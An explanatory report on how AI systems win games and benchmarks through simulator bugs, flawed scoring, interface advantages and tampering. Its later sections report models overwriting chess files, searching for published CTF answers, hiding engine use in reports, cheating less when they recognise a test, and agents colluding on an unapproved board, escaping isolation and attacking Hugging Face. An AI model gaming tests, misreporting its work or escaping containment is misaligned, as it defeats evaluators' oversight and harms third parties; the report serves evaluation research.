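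Like real muscles, the body's muscles responded with a delay and pulled with a force that depended on their length and speed. But the pelvis, torso and head were one rigid piece, and the whole body could move only in a vertical plane, so the runner, unlike a real one, did not have to keep itself from falling sideways.

To measure how natural the running was, the organisers reran the submitted controllers on flat ground and compared the joint angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated runners' hips swung too far in both directions. Their knees were too bent when the foot landed, and bent most about 80% of the way through each stride, compared with 65% for the people. The organisers suggest that the hips moved too much because the two-dimensional model's legs couldn't swing outwards and had to lift higher to clear the ground.

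The ligament penalty was meant to discourage movements that would injure a real runner, but a mistake made it almost worthless. The formula was

score = distance − 10⁻⁷ × ∫√L dt,

where L is the sum of the squared ligament forces. A constant load of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car, would have cost a runner one centimetre over the full 10 seconds.

*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) collects anecdotal accounts from eight teams. One team's early agents hopped with both legs together, and later ones ran with one leg straight until the team added a reward for bending the knees. Another team's agent began to use large obstacles as stepping stones. None of these behaviors breaks the laws of physics, though some would be poor ways for a person to run.

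One team sped up the simulator about threefold during training by loosening its accuracy from 0.1% to 3%. The official grader kept the stricter setting, and the team noticed no significant change in score, so their runner, at least, does not seem to have depended on the extra numerical error. Together with the measured joint angles, this suggests that the simplified body distorted the results more than any bug did.

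The next year's contest allowed movement in three dimensions and replaced one leg with a prosthesis. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues also added a penalty for muscle effort to encourage natural movement (*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, 2019), but it could take away at most 0.019 of the 10 points available at each step. The winning team found that early agents walked sideways like crabs or dragged a leg, and that these gaits earned almost equal rewards. The gaits, which the penalty barely discouraged, failed mainly when the contest demanded a change of speed, because the agents tended to fall. Even the 2019 contest's model was "in many ways quite simplistic", according to *OstrichRL* (2021), a paper on a simulated ostrich, because it had no arms and only its legs had muscles.

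### Learned simulators

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary physics engine. In a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings predicts what happens next from the current situation and the agent's action. The network has no explicit rule that objects are solid or that energy is conserved. It follows such rules only as far as it has learned them from the recordings, and its predictions can be badly wrong in situations the recordings don't cover.

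Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a learned version of a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

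In early experiments the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, much as if a player could read the game engine's memory. It could therefore learn which movements made the network predict wrongly.

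Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the learned game more random. Their network predicted a range of possible next frames with probabilities, and the simulator drew one of them. A setting called temperature controlled how varied the draws were. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 runs of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Overstatement |
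|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so the nearly perfect score at that setting reflects the lack of danger more than a clever exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber separately observed fireballs vanishing, but they did not report how often this happened.

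More randomness helped up to a point. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less, though its real scores varied much less from run to run. To find the best temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game, which is easy with Doom but expensive with a robot.

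In 2025 and 2026 developers also tested robots in much larger learned simulators, called video world models. Such a model takes a camera image and a series of robot commands and generates a video of what would happen. It need not compute weight or friction. If most of its training videos show a gripper closing and an object then rising, it may show the object rising even when the gripper has closed beside it. Objects may also merge, or pass through each other while out of view. A policy can then succeed in ways that real physics would not allow. If developers also train the policy in the model, it can learn to exploit these errors, which Dharna and colleagues describe as new laws of physics.

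Someone or something must also judge whether the robot in the video succeeded, and this is often another AI model. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI-written robot programs, cite a test of 13 such judges. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both. A policy that truly succeeds in 20% of attempts would then appear to succeed in

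0.20 × 0.77 + 0.80 × 0.23 ≈ 34%

of them, even if every video were physically correct. The same judge would understate a good policy, giving 66% to one that succeeds 80% of the time. Li and colleagues add that researchers rarely measure whether a success in a simulator carries over to the real robot.

### Why the remedies leave exploits behind

The most direct remedy is to tighten the rules that an agent has exploited. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Such changes work against the known exploit, but the agent may find another. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not forbid. After they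 corrected the model, the program found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. Halving the time step roughly halves the rate at which Euler's method creates energy, but it doubles the number of steps and doesn't eliminate the error. Developers who need millions of runs have a reason to reduce accuracy instead, as one team did with the running simulator.

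In domain randomisation, developers vary a simulator's physical parameters, such as mass, friction and motor strength, from one training run to the next, instead of making the simulator more accurate. Training then favours the policy with the best average score across these versions. An exploit that works only at one value of friction will fail in most of them, so it will score lower on average than a strategy that doesn't rely on simulator errors.

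Training across randomised versions of a simulation can still favour an exploit that works in many of them. Suppose a legitimate strategy always scores 60, while an exploit scores 100 where it works and 10 where it fails. The exploit has the higher average if it works in more than about 56% of the versions. Randomisation also can't remove an error that every version shares. Box surfing depended on a force that acted in mid-air, and changing the weight of the boxes or the friction of the floor would not have removed that force. Surfing still emerged when Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, the number of players and the sizes of some boxes.

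Noise in the agent's sensors or movements makes exploits that need precision less reliable. Pushing a ramp through a wall required just the right angle, so small random errors would often prevent it. Such errors would have less effect on a creature that gains a little energy from each of hundreds of vibrations, because a few failures would barely reduce the total. Too much noise, or the wrong kind, makes the simulator less realistic. The Habitat team suspected that its own motion noise had this effect.

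Designers can also penalise implausible motion or end a run when it occurs. They must anticipate what the agent might do, and any penalty must be large enough to change its behaviour, which the ligament penalty was not. Walking tests commonly stop when the body drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a simulated humanoid, it fell over at once and learned to propel itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had blocked a whole family of movements that no one had examined. Such rules can also block good solutions. A penalty on jerky movement, for example, might have ruled out the arm that swung itself round by inertia.

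For learned simulators, Ha and Schmidhuber also propose alternating between simulation and reality. The agent acts in the real environment, and the developers add the new recordings to the simulator's training data. This corrects the simulator's errors in the places the agent visits, but further training changes the agent's policy and may lead it to places where the simulator is still wrong.

Each remedy therefore removes some exploits or makes them less rewarding, but none proves that no others exist. To prove that, developers would need an exact account of what real physics allows, in a form they can compute, and they use a simulator because they don't have one. They also can't test every sequence of actions. In hide-and-seek, each agent chooses at every step whether to grab and whether to lock, which gives four combinations. Over a 240-step game, that makes about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sequences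 for each agent, before counting movement. Rogero similarly concludes that making tests for today's language models harder to exploit reduces cheating, but that preventing all of it is usually not feasible.

A long search that finds no new exploit is also weak evidence that none remain. In hide-and-seek, about 270 million games passed between the hiders' defence against ramps and the first box surfing, even though the movement rule had allowed surfing from the start.

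## Strategies that win only under the contest's rules or scoring

Box surfing depended on an error in the simulator's physics. Even when the software works as intended, if the scoring formula or the rules reward the wrong thing, an AI system can win with a strategy that would be worthless elsewhere. A famous early case comes from a spaceship wargame.

### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national wargame championship with a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko. The game was *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Each player had one trillion credits to build a fleet. Players chose the size, engines, armour and weapons of every ship, and each choice left less money or space for the others. Dice and tables then settled the battles, so a player could win or lose at the design stage.

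Eurisko searched for designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which it could also modify and combine into new ones. It ran simulated battles between designs and looked for patterns in the results. One pattern was that the best value for a design choice was often close to an extreme but not at it.

Most of the other players built around 20 ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and armed with many small weapons. Retellings disagree about how well armoured they were. In Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 New Yorker article *How David Beats Goliath*, Lenat recalls that the enemy sank ship after ship, but that it didn't matter because so many were left. The fleet also had a tiny, agile craft that could turn a lost battle into a draw because opponents could hardly hit it.

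For the 1982 championship, the organisers changed the rules to give weight to a fleet's agility, which should have hurt a slow swarm. Damaged ships lowered the whole fleet's agility, so Eurisko had the fleet sink its own damaged ships, and Lenat won again. The organisers then told him they would end the event if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

Lenat did much of the work. After each long run he went through Eurisko's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. In his 1983 paper he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. The split is his own guess, and there is no obvious way to check it.

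Lenat broke no rules, and there are no real space battles to compare the result with, so it is fully valid as a win at *Trillion Credit Squadron*. It is misleading only as evidence about something else, such as how to build a navy. The game didn't penalize players for losing crews, which made a fleet of expendable ships far more attractive than it would be to an admiral. Sinking one's own damaged ships is less artificial, because real navies have done it to keep a fleet moving, though they take the crew off first.

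Eurisko won by searching a long rulebook for combinations that experienced players had dismissed. That skill is useful wherever written rules decide the outcome, as in tax law, but it did not make Eurisko a general strategist. Lenat came to think that such programs stalled because they knew too little about the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

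### A Go win that depends on how the board is counted

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and each tries to control more of the board. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. During training, an adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. In the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

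Their first adversary won because of how the game was scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove these "dead" stones before counting. Programs can't easily negotiate, so KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. If White surrounds 100 empty points but one dead black stone remains among them, White scores nothing for those points.

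The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured them but passed too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won on the count. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing each move directly from its network without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

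No Go player would score the game this way. Human players would remove the adversary's stones and declare KataGo the winner by a huge margin. Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it hasn't learned to play Go well.

The objection is right that the strategy would fail in ordinary Go, which makes it an exploit. But KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and Wang and colleagues ran it with those rules switched on, so passing early was a blunder by the standard it was supposed to meet.

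Wang and colleagues also gave a reply that doesn't depend on the convention. They patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. The patched version was about as strong as the original, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then trained a new adversary against it.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When the patched KataGo played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary still won 95.7%. Against the unpatched KataGo at ten million positions per move, it won 72%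 of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. People would score these games the same way, because KataGo actually loses the stones.

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

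KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The adversary then won very few games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another retrained adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move.

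Amateurs also beat the ring-capturing adversary, so its wins over KataGo are evidence of skill at finding one opponent's weaknesses rather than skill at Go. KataGo's record against people trying to play well is real, but it poorly predicted how KataGo would do against an opponent looking for its mistakes. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and evidently seldom set itself this trap.

### A driving score that rewards stopping

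A scoring formula can reward a bad strategy even without an opponent. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving programs. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction:

driving score = route completion × 0.50^(pedestrians hit) × 0.60^(vehicles hit) × 0.70^(red lights run) × …

Suppose a car drives a 10-kilometre route and hits another vehicle at 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilometres. If it finishes the route, its score is

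100 × 0.60⁴ ≈ 13.

If it stops for good just before the second collision, it has completed 40% of the route with one collision, and its score is

40 × 0.60 = 24.

The car nearly doubles its score by stopping before the end of the route. Each further kilometre adds a fixed amount to route completion, but a collision cuts the score so far by 40%. For a car that collides at a steady rate, the best place to stop is after about 1/ln(1/0.60) ≈ 2 times the average distance between collisions, however long the route is. A car that collides once per kilometre should stop after about 2 kilometres. Finishing the route is better only if the car averages at least half the route between collisions.

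Zimmerlin and co-authors, who took first and second place in the two tracks of the 2024 CARLA challenge, described a design flaw in the metric in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) and proposed a modified score for future challenges. The formula has since changed. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard divides by a sum instead of multiplying by each penalty in turn:

driving score = route completion / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …),

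where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the weight of that type. With a weight of 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, the car in the example scores 100 / 3.8 ≈ 26 for finishing and 40 / 1.7 ≈ 24 for stopping early. A car that crashes at a steady rate now always gains by driving on. That removes the reason to stop, though it also means that a dangerous car has no reason to pull over.

A high score under the old formula could reflect careful driving or a well-chosen stopping point. Choosing that point takes skill, because the developer has to know how often the car crashes. Real self-driving cars also need to recognise when to stop. But the formula gave equal credit for stopping at a fixed distance and for stopping because the road ahead looked dangerous, and a passenger would want only the second kind of stop.

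### Winning at chess without playing it

Eurisko also produced an early case of tampering. The program gave each heuristic a rating that rose when the heuristic helped create something valuable. According to Lenat's 1983 paper, one heuristic reached a very high rating by adding its own name to the lists of creators of valuable discoveries. Lenat had to prevent the program from changing part of itself.

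Language-model agents do this on a larger scale because they can usually run commands on the computer that hosts the test. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Fortune (2025) reports that some models got Stockfish to choose their moves for them and others overwrote the game's files. According to the abstract of Palisade's paper, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often used such methods by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after Palisade told them that normal play would not work.

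A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, which hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. Anyone who saw only the results would have thought o3 could beat one of the best chess players in existence.

Some critics object to the word "cheating" here because the models were told to win and had access to the files, and editing files is normal for a software agent. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this objection on a similar chess task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability to play chess". It used the chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

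Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning". Astra used the engine in only one of the next ten games and lost the other nine. Hoang concludes that many of the earlier wins may have come from a different reading of the instructions, since a model trained to use tools could count those tools as part of its ability. Ten games is a small sample, and Hoang had tried 41 versions of the wording to find ones that worked. Brendan Long commented on the post that this explanation does little to reassure users, who need to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean.

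The dispute matters much less for judging a model's chess than for judging its honesty. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating on a test if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood an implicit one. By that standard, Astra's 19 wins are no evidence of how well it plays chess, however it interpreted the instructions. They do show that it can find and use a strong tool on an unfamiliar computer, which many employers would value more than skill at chess.

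### Cheating on security challenges

Tampering is harder to spot when the model might have succeeded honestly. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. An automatic scorer checks the flag but not how the player got it. Many of these challenges come from past competitions, whose entrants have published their solutions.

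In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 such challenges of medium difficulty from Cybench, a widely used collection. The models could use the web and had a 30-minute limit per challenge. Each model tried every challenge three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure.

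The team then audited every attempt. A language model read the full record of each one, and a separate program searched the records for suspicious commands and web searches. The language model rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled those that remained. The team counted an attempt as cheating if the agent searched for the solution to the specific challenge or looked for the flag on its own computer instead of attacking the target, but not if it only looked up a general technique.

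| Instruction | Passes | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 204 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Forbidden actions and warning | 185 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Removing those passes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The drop was much larger for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten challenges, but only two without cheating.

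Earlier audits of the same collection found far less cheating. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs. A separate study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%.

The 37.1% figure is higher than NIST's partly because it is a share of passes only, while NIST's is a share of all logs, including failures. The 78 passes with cheating make up 15.4% of the 506 attempts in the condition with no instruction, which is still about 50 times NIST's rate.

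Instructions also affect how much cheating occurs. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged it. Under their own strongest warning, passes that involved cheating fell to 2.2% of all attempts and 5.9% of passes. The 5.9% is not far from the 3.4% that Stein, Brown and colleagues found.

The remaining difference probably comes from the models, the search tool and the definition of cheating. NIST published its count in late 2025, and most of the models in the Dreadnode audit are newer. Dreadnode also gave its agents a ready-made web search tool, and 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating involved web searches. Kouremetis and colleagues flagged any search that named the challenge or its competition, while Stein, Brown and colleagues counted only successful attempts that relied on a published solution or on overwriting the tests.

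Under that broad definition, a model that searches for a solution, finds nothing useful and then solves the challenge by itself still counts as having cheated. So 37.1% is the share of passes in which the model tried to cheat, and the share in which it passed because of cheating may be smaller.

The results under the second instruction, which asked the models to work legitimately, suggest that it is a good deal smaller. The average clean pass rate rose by about ten points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20, while its passes with cheating fell from 11 to 0. The team estimates that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about 4 challenges, so it is unlikely to explain a rise of 12. Opus could evidently solve most of these challenges and had been taking the easier route. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 2.

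A pass with cheating is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has the skill the challenge was meant to test. For an average model in this group, 36% is probably a better estimate of ability without cheating than 26%. An evaluator judging how dangerous a model is should prefer the higher figure, since a real attacker would tell the model to do its best.

Even under the sternest instruction against cheating, eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating, and seven began searching their own computer for the flag, which they had not done before. In seven attempts, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such instructions as a free first step, but consider cutting off the internet and using unpublished challenges more reliable.

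### Whether newer models cheat less

All of these audits came before the current models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks and found that all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. A month earlier, the evaluation group METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had tested the same way. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

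Some of the newest models have much lower figures in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Opus 5. Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Within these two companies, the newer models cheat less, though xAI's Grok 4.7 still cheated in 50.9% of runs. The error ranges are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

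The figures do not show a fall from 37.1% to 0.8%, because these tasks are not hacking puzzles with published solutions. A model's cheating rate also varies widely from one test to another. On a different set of tasks, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both models.

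A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In one task designed to tempt it, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate on an obvious test could overstate how honestly the model behaves at work. Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its solutions, and peralice at first mistook these cases for grader errors.

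In July 2026, AI agents showed more hacking ability by trying to cheat on a benchmark than an honest score would have shown. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers. Any ExploitGym points earned this way would be weak evidence that the agents could solve its exercises. But they had escaped a closed test environment and broken into a real company's systems, which was a harder and more realistic test of hacking than the benchmark.

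## Contests in which the AI sees more or acts faster than its opponent

A contest can have accurate physics and fair scoring and still favour one side through its interface, which determines what a player sees, how fast and precisely they can act, and which tools they may use. A person plays a video game through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. A program may instead receive the exact position of every visible object as numbers and send its commands straight to the game. When the program wins, better decisions and better access both contribute to the score. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Falco had better access because it received perfect state information.

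Seeing more or acting faster than an opponent overstates an AI's ability only if the AI would not have the same advantage in the real situation. Computers react faster than people outside games too, so a win that depends on quick reactions may carry over to a real machine. But if the AI won because it had an error-free map, the result will not carry over to a place without one. A developer can measure how much the advantage contributes by restricting the AI to what a human can see and do and checking how far its results fall.

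### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands dozens of units in real time. In January 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind presented its agent AlphaStar, which had won ten out of ten games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. According to a report on the esports site TL.net, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the agents in these games saw the whole map at once, except for enemy units outside their own side's range of vision. A human sees only a small part of the map at a time, and moving the view takes time and attention.

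DeepMind then gave a new agent a human-like field of view, and MaNa beat it in a live game. He scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which defeated AlphaStar's large force of Stalkers. One reader of the site suggested that the headline should have been 10–0 for one interface and 0–1 for the other. A single game is weak evidence, though, because even an agent that usually beats MaNa will sometimes lose to him. DeepMind also estimated the new agent's rating at over 7,000, a level that only top players reach.

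The other complaint was about speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute in January, fewer than the professionals. But in battles it produced short bursts of precise commands at more than 1,000 a minute, which let it manage several groups of Stalkers at once. Many human clicks are repeats or corrections, so even at equal rates the agent would have got more done.

DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it described in Nature later that year. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argue that the game's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. The new AlphaStar had to move a camera, and its commands took effect after a delay. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and its peak rates were well below those of human players. The cap works out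 at 264 actions a minute, but the short window matters more than the rate, because an agent capped only by the minute could have waited through a quiet stretch and used most of its 264 actions in ten seconds of fighting.

Under these conditions AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* puts it within the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers. It could not beat the very best players. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because DeepMind also changed the training and the task. The January agents played one of the game's three races on one map, and the later ones played all three on any map. Still, most of AlphaStar's skill evidently did not depend on the wide view or the bursts.

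AlphaStar's human opponents had agreed to face it at some point but did not know in which match, so they couldn't study it for weaknesses, as the adversary programs did with KataGo. The computer scientist Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and was "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

Some players thought the argument over speed was misguided. In the discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional wrote that skill at StarCraft *is* the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. This is a good defence of AlphaStar's wins as wins at StarCraft, but it doesn't show whether the agent was a better strategist, because a player who acts faster can win with a worse plan.

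Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling one character. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at each step instead of an image. Human players could get the same information, but had to move the view or click on things to see some of it. The system reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds a person typically needs to respond to something they see.

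The match also used a reduced version of the game. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed several items that let one player control extra units. The smaller hero pool cut the number of possible pairings of two five-hero teams from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. The limits applied to both teams, but OpenAI Five had trained only on the reduced game, while the professionals could not use much of what they had practised. Hand-written scripts also decided which items the AI's heroes bought.

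OpenAI then let the public play against the system for several days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This was a much better test than two games against one team, because thousands of people could try unusual strategies and use what they learned in later games. But the system still played only the reduced game and received its data directly. OpenAI never published results for the full set of heroes or for a version that had to read the screen, so there is no equivalent of AlphaStar's second, more limited test.

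### Language models that get a map

Today's language models often start at a disadvantage because they read game screens less reliably than people do and may take seconds to choose a button. Developers help them through a harness, the software that turns a game into inputs a model can read and carries out the actions it chooses. Pokémon has become the usual test. Its older games wait for the player to act and take a person a few dozen hours to finish.

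Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with substantial help from its harness. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, the harness read part of the game's memory and overlaid some of that information on the screenshot. It also recorded every map square the model had explored and how many times it had visited each one, so Gemini didn't have to remember where it had been. A "pathfinder" tool planned routes, and another tool helped with boulder puzzles.

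Both tools were further copies of Gemini with specialised instructions, so the model planned its own routes, although it relied on a map it did not have to draw. The stored map and the data from memory are closer to perfect state information, since a human player gets neither.

Gemini did far worse without this help. On VideoGameBench, where models see only raw screenshots and press buttons in real time, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the games on average. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, adds that scores on *Pokémon Crystal* ranged from 0 to 0.9%. Comparing 0.48% with a finished game exaggerates the effect of the harness, because VideoGameBench uses other games, allows much less playing time and keeps the games running while the model generates a response.

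*Thinking on Maps* (2025) made a more controlled comparison, using map exercises instead of a commercial game. It tested the same models with different formats for storing what they had learned about a map. Changing the format raised Claude 4.5's accuracy at planning routes from 58% to 95%. Across all the exercises, five models scored between 44% and 79% with the worse of these two formats and between 56% and 86% with the better one. Someone who saw only one of Claude's two scores could conclude that it plans routes poorly or that it hardly ever fails, depending on the format used.

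Comparisons of whole harnesses are harder to interpret because the harnesses usually differ in several ways. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two for Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The basic one gives the model the instructions and the conversation so far. The other adds organised notes, a list of landmarks and a summary of the area explored, but also a longer game guide and strategic advice for the current floor. If a model does better with the second, the improvement may come from better memory or from the added guidance.

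Progress depends on the model as well as the harness. With Google's harness held constant, changing the Gemini model strongly affected progress. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, models that played *Pokémon Red* from a text description of the game scored from 0 (o3-mini) to 83.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Adding screenshots left Gemini's score unchanged and raised GPT-4o's only from 38.9 to 41.7, well within the variation between runs. The text already contained nearly everything these models could use, so a high score on this test is little evidence that a model can read a screen.

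Newer models need less help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a navigation tool and text drawn from the game's memory, took about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third of eight gyms. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only vision and a minimal harness. Anyone who credited the earlier successes entirely to harnesses would have underestimated how soon models could do without them.

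Even without the harness, the model has information that a new player lacks. When qingze repeated the experiment, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. The model had evidently learned walkthroughs of this famous game during training. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze gives an unmeasured impression that half of the model's fluency came from these walkthroughs, and retests the model on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026.

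A change to the interface can make an AI look faster when progress is measured in turns. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, and a commenter there points out that it could queue more button presses per turn than earlier versions could. Its lower turn count therefore partly reflects a change in the harness. The commenter suspects that Opus 4.7 would look slower than its predecessors if measured by button presses, but agrees that finishing the game was a clear improvement.

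### Doctors working alone

An interface can also put the human at a disadvantage. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and human physicians diagnosed the same simulated patients. On very hard cases the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

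The hard cases were 304 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which selects them for their difficulty and teaching value. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers turned each one into a simulation. The player reads two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

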